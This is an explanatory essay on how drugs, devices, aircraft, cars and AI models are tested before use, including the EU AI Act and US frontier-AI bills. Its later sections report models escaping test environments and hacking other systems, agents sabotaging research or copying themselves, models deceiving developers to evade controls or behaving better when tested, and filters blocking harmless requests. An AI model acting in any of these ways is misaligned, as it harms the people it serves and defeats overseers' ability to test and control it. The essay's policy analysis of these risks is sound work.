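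Even good records are hard to interpret without a comparison group, as with the before-and-after studies of kidney alerts, and comparison groups disappear as a feature spreads. Since September 2011, all new American cars have been required to have stability control, which in practice means they also have anti-lock brakes. Kahane and Dang noted in 2009 that their data would not grow much because cars without anti-lock brakes were wearing out. Manufacturers had sold the brakes for about nine years before the first American studies of their effect in cars. Deaths caused by air bags also became clear only after millions of cars had them. A company that randomly delays a feature for some users can make the comparison before everyone has the feature.

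Withdrawal may also come too late or be incomplete. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A patient whose cancer the software missed may no longer be treatable, and a nurse who has stopped checking patients may not start again when the hospital switches off an alarm. The first stage of a release should therefore be small enough that its worst plausible result is acceptable. Even a release to one customer fails that condition if the system can fill an occupied vault with carbon dioxide.

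## What each sector requires before use

Companies cannot always decide for themselves how much to test before the first stage of a release. In the United States, a drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, and Boeing needs a certificate from the FAA before airlines can carry passengers in a new model. A carmaker does not need NHTSA's permission to sell a new model, and OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to launch its teen mode.

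| Product | What the maker has to show | Main evidence | Who checks before use | When the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (US) | It works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | Clinical trials | FDA | Major changes need approval |
| Medium-risk medical device (US) | It is as safe and effective as an earlier device | Mostly laboratory tests | FDA | New clearance if safety or effectiveness could change significantly |
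| Exempt advice software for doctors (US) | Nothing | None required | Nobody | No review |
| Airliner (US) | Dangerous failures are rare enough | Failure analysis, ground and flight tests | FAA, partly through the maker's own staff | Amended certificate |
| Car (US) | It meets each safety standard | Maker's own tests | Nobody | Maker certifies again |
| Car (EU) | It meets each regulation | Tests that an approved laboratory runs or witnesses | National authority | Authority extends the approval |
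| High-risk AI outside regulated products (EU, from December 2027) | It meets the AI Act's requirements | Maker's risk analysis and tests | Usually the maker itself | New assessment after a substantial change |
| Frontier AI model (US) | Nothing under federal law | Developers' and government tests | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | No public rule |

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for whole products, so a safety feature may get either more scrutiny than the product it protects or much less.

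### Drugs and their warnings

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. In phase 1 trials, the company usually gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials involve 300 to 3,000. The company must then provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and the FDA weighs the benefits against the risks.

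Rare harms can go undetected in all three phases. For drugs intended for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions, an international guideline recommends safety data on about 1,500 people, including at least 100 who have taken the drug for a year. If none of those 100 had a serious reaction, the rule of three implies that as many as 3 percent of long-term users could still have one.

The FDA requires applicants to present their results separately by sex, age and race. This makes harm to one group harder to hide, but a trial may still include too few people from that group to detect it.

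A drug warning requires much less evidence than the drug itself. A company with new evidence that its drug causes some harm can add most kinds of warning to the label and notify the FDA at the same time, but it has to wait for approval to weaken a warning. Nobody has to show that doctors and patients will respond to a new warning in a way that leaves patients better off, so the FDA could put its antidepressant warnings on labels across the country without first testing them in a trial.

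This rule is sensible for an instruction like "do not take with alcohol", since hiding a known danger for years would be hard to defend. It is less convincing for a prominent warning meant to change how parents and doctors treat depression.

Congress requires somewhat more when the FDA orders a formal safety programme, such as allowing only specially certified pharmacies to supply a drug. For new drugs, the company must normally assess whether the programme is meeting its goals after 18 months, three years and seven years. But these programmes usually start everywhere at once, so the assessments have the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of kidney alerts.

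### Medical devices and hospital software

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. The maker of a pacemaker must show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial, while most bandages need no review. Devices in between usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Most devices cleared through 510(k) need no clinical data, and most AI devices reach the American market through this route.

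The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device. Suppose each generation of a cancer detector finds 3 percent fewer cancers than the one before, a difference too small for a modest study to detect. After ten generations, the newest detector finds 26 percent fewer than the original. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that the 510(k) process was not designed to show that devices are safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process, but Congress has kept it.

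When a maker changes a cleared device, it decides for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and therefore needs a new clearance. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change made to reduce a known risk, or because patients have been hurt, will probably need one. So a company that wants to add an important alarm to an infusion pump may have to wait for the FDA while patients keep using the pump without it. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the company, which is short compared with drug trials. Updates that only protect a device against hackers do not need a new clearance.

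AI devices need updates more often than pumps do, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what might go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that looks for strokes, as long as the new version still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a set of test scans.

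Under such a plan, the FDA approves the test but doesn't see the result before patients are affected. The maker could also overestimate how well a new version performs. If it trains 20 equally good versions, tests them all on scans from the same 300 strokes and keeps the best, luck alone could make that version look up to 3 percentage points better than it is. The plan therefore needs to specify how often the maker may reuse the test scans.

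Some hospital software needs no review. Congress decided in 2016 that software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information about the patient, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

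A pop-up that points out a rise in creatinine and shows the test results could plausibly meet all four conditions, although the trial in six American hospitals raised the possibility that such an alert causes deaths. The last condition relies on the doctor's judgment for safety, but nobody has to test whether busy doctors review the basis for an alert. The FDA said in 2022 that software warning of an emergency such as sepsis is a device, but hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model without an FDA review. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance for some software that recommends a single option.

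European rules are stricter here and generally require a certificate from an outside body for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. On subgroup harm, the FDA recommends that device makers report clinical study results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, but many devices have no clinical study.

### Airliners

An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design of a model. The maker has to test the aircraft on the ground and in flight and show that each possible failure is rare enough given how severe its consequences would be. FAA guidance allows "major" failures about once in 100,000 flight hours, "hazardous" ones once in 10 million, and "catastrophic" ones once in a billion. In 2024, the FAA rewrote its rules to apply these categories more consistently across an airliner's systems.

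Nobody can check a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 failure in 100 affects both sensors, perhaps because one mechanic set both wrongly, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

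A safety feature on an aircraft goes through the same analysis as any other system, and the standard depends on what would happen if it failed. A system that can push the nose down therefore has to be far more reliable than a reading light, whatever its purpose. This is a better principle than basing the standard on whether a system was added for safety, but it works only if engineers rate the consequences of failure correctly, which Boeing did not do with MCAS.

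In December 2020, Congress changed the law to make such mistakes less likely. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how the system might fail, and they face fines for withholding this information. The FAA still lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, but for critical features, it first has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

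The same law required new airliners to have a modern system for sorting out cockpit alarms. Congress later exempted two new versions of the 737 MAX on two conditions. Boeing had to improve how the aircraft measures its angle of attack, and it had to give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings, because these endanger the people on board.

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft model, the FAA can amend the model's existing certificate. The newest rules then apply to the parts that have changed significantly, unless applying them would be impractical or add little to safety. The 737 MAX shares a certificate with the original 737, which the FAA approved in 1967.

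The FAA has a simpler approval route for optional safety equipment on small aircraft, such as an angle-of-attack dial, if the equipment's failure could not create a serious hazard. This is one of the few cases where a regulator deliberately asks for less evidence because a device is meant to improve safety. That seems reasonable for a dial, though a pilot could come to rely on one that gives wrong readings.

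Aircraft certification rules mostly don't distinguish between groups of passengers, because a crash usually endangers everyone aboard. The evacuation test is an exception. The manufacturer must show that everyone can leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds using half of its exits. At least 40 percent of the passengers must be female, at least 35 percent must be over 50, and three dolls represent babies. All the passengers must be in normal health, so the test can't show how long someone in a wheelchair would take to get out.

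### Cars in America and Europe

American carmakers certify their own cars. A company declares that a model meets every federal safety standard and can start selling it the same day. NHTSA later buys some cars and tests them. It can fine a company whose cars fail and order it to fix them.

Where no standard covers a feature, the maker does not have to test it. Companies sold automatic emergency braking for more than a decade before NHTSA adopted a standard for it, and could update the software at any time. They can also remove a safety feature that no standard requires. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the European think tank CFG, says that Uber engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving test car because they worried it would make the car drive too cautiously. The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

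Required features are much harder to remove. The law forbids carmakers, dealers and garages to disable them, so when some parents and short drivers wanted switches to turn off their air bags in the 1990s, NHTSA had to create an exception. From 1998, owners could apply to the agency for permission to have a switch fitted, although carmakers had needed nobody's permission to install the air bags.

In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a model. An approved laboratory runs or witnesses the tests, and a national authority issues the approval, which is valid in every member country. The authority also checks that the cars the factory builds continue to match the approved model. The maker needs a certified process for managing software updates, and must go back to the authority if an update affects something the approval covers. If a car uses technology that the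 rules don't yet allow, the maker must show that the car would be at least as safe as the rules require.

The road death rate is much lower in the EU than in the United States, but people in the EU also drive less, on different roads and in smaller vehicles, so the difference doesn't show that type approval works better. Outside approval mainly prevents a company from misreporting its results. It would not have saved the children killed by the first air bags, because an independent laboratory would have run the same crash test with the same adult dummies.

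NHTSA corrected that test in 2000. The standard now includes dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a woman about 4 feet 11 inches tall. For the child dummies, the bag must either stay off or open gently enough to pass. The standard protects particular subgroups better than a duty to report average results would, but regulators wrote these requirements only after they knew which people air bags were killing.

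### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats some safety features as a separate category called safety components. As adopted in 2024, it defined these as parts that fulfil a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An example would be AI that keeps a lift from moving while someone is in the doorway.

Such AI counts as "high-risk" if it is part of a product on the Act's list, such as a lift or a medical device, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act also treats safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure as high-risk. AI that protects a lift's passengers can therefore face more scrutiny than AI that chooses where the lift waits. As with American devices, the Act leaves out software that only protects against hackers. Cars and aircraft mostly follow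 their own sector's rules.

The Act also covers uses outside such products, including recruitment, education and policing. But many safety features are in neither group. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk product, so a filter or crisis detector added to it needs no assessment under these rules. A school's gun detector probably needs none either, because it detects objects by shape rather than identifying people by their faces or bodies.

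The maker of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias, keep records, and make human oversight possible. Before sale, the maker must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups and, where appropriate, report in the instructions how well the system performs for particular groups. On paper, this is one of the strongest duties to look for subgroup harm in any of these regimes, though much depends on how "where appropriate" is interpreted.

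The next step is the conformity assessment. A medical device or lift goes to the outside body that already assesses such products. For most other high-risk uses, the maker checks its own management system, documents and design process, signs a declaration, and registers the system in an EU database. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor if the maker has not followed recognised standards. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker described in the first assessment don't count as substantial, as with the FDA's plans for AI devices.

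Makers do not have to do any of this yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general starting date is still August 2, 2026. The amendments also include a special rule for machinery and a way to ease the requirements for sectors that already have similar rules.

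According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the EU's reason for the delay is that the technical standards need to be ready first. That is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the later date, 2028, applies to safety components in regulated products, where a failure is especially likely to injure someone. Until then, preventing such failures will depend on existing product rules.

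### Frontier models

No US federal law requires anyone to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before release. The main developers still test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and compare the results with limits in their own policies.

Government institutes test some models too. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The companies supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. Tests on these versions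 can't show whether the safeguards themselves hurt anyone.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a separate process. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gave CAISI no role. The order focuses on cyberattacks, so a model could pass and still give dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager.

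The process is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the process is voluntary in name only. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to show GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and on July 8 the government cleared it for a broad launch.

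OpenAI did agree, and the think tank can't prove that it did so out of fear. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose access to the market is not in a good position to refuse. The delay was only 12 days, which GPT-5.6 spent in what amounted to the first stage of a staged release. A delay that short is worthwhile if the testers could find something serious in that time.

In August 2026, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for vetting models. The public therefore doesn't know what a frontier model has to do to pass, or whether a company must have the model vetted again after updating it. By contrast, carmakers and the public can both read the standard that sets the speeds at which a car must brake for a test dummy. There are good reasons to keep some test questions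 secret, especially those about weapons, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made further promises to the White House in September and have now agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. These pledges are also voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

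European law goes further, though it does not require approval. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asks Congress to replace voluntary testing with binding rules, including mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were already working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state laws.

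By early December, Congress had three detailed AI proposals before it, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to drug approval. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.

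Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, a new official would license and oversee the organisations, according to Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that duties under that version grew with a company's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and the largest, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed organisation for continuous assessment.

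The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

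Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for income, while a private organisation may worry about losing a client. Licensing reduces that problem, since an organisation that passes a dangerous model could lose its licence. However, the best government testers could earn much more at the companies they inspect, and the FAA's experience shows how little a regulator can check when the manufacturer understands the system better than the agency does.

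Timing is another drawback of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". Some rules could start sooner, such as a duty to report incidents, which does not need new tests.

Some in the industry want weaker rules than these. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. A June draft of another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

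These bills mainly target catastrophes, so they would do little to check ordinary safety features. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a "critical safety incident" meant stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A filter that cut off thousands of people in a suicidal crisis, or one that blocked harmless messages in a particular dialect, would not obviously count. Meanwhile, New York and California require companion chatbots to give reminders that nobody had shown to be safe. A law could close this gap cheaply by requiring large developers to publish how often their filters block harmless requests, broken down by language and age group.

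### Testing before a model is used at all

A new drug can't hurt the public while it is stored in a laboratory, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a powerful AI model can. Its January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, describes three dangers that a test just before release would come too late to prevent: someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended while the company is training it or using it internally. An AI agent might, for instance, sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

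The third danger seemed more speculative in January 2025 than it does now. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say in their statement that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The coalition that wrote to the Senate cites the same kind of incident as a reason to examine models before internal as well as public use.

METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but it also wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before a model is widely used inside the company. It wants them to forecast what the next model will be able to do, monitor how staff and AI agents use it, and tell the public how they manage these risks. CFG would start even earlier, by having governments decide which systems are too dangerous to develop. That would avoid having to test a dangerous model, but it requires a good forecast of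 what a model will do before anyone has built it.

CFG also warns that a capable model might recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and the cars passed official tests in America and Europe. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to, so evaluators also need to watch how it behaves in ordinary use.

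The draft SAFE AI Act partly addresses METR's objection. Evaluators would also test models before internal use, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is milder and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

A test before internal use would have to be quick, because developers produce many versions of a model and testing each one means running it. They could give every version a short test on an isolated computer, and a longer one if it did much better than the previous version. A thief can steal a model's weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if the company has withdrawn the model from the public or stopped its own staff from using it. The company can learn from testing how well it needs to guard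 the weights.
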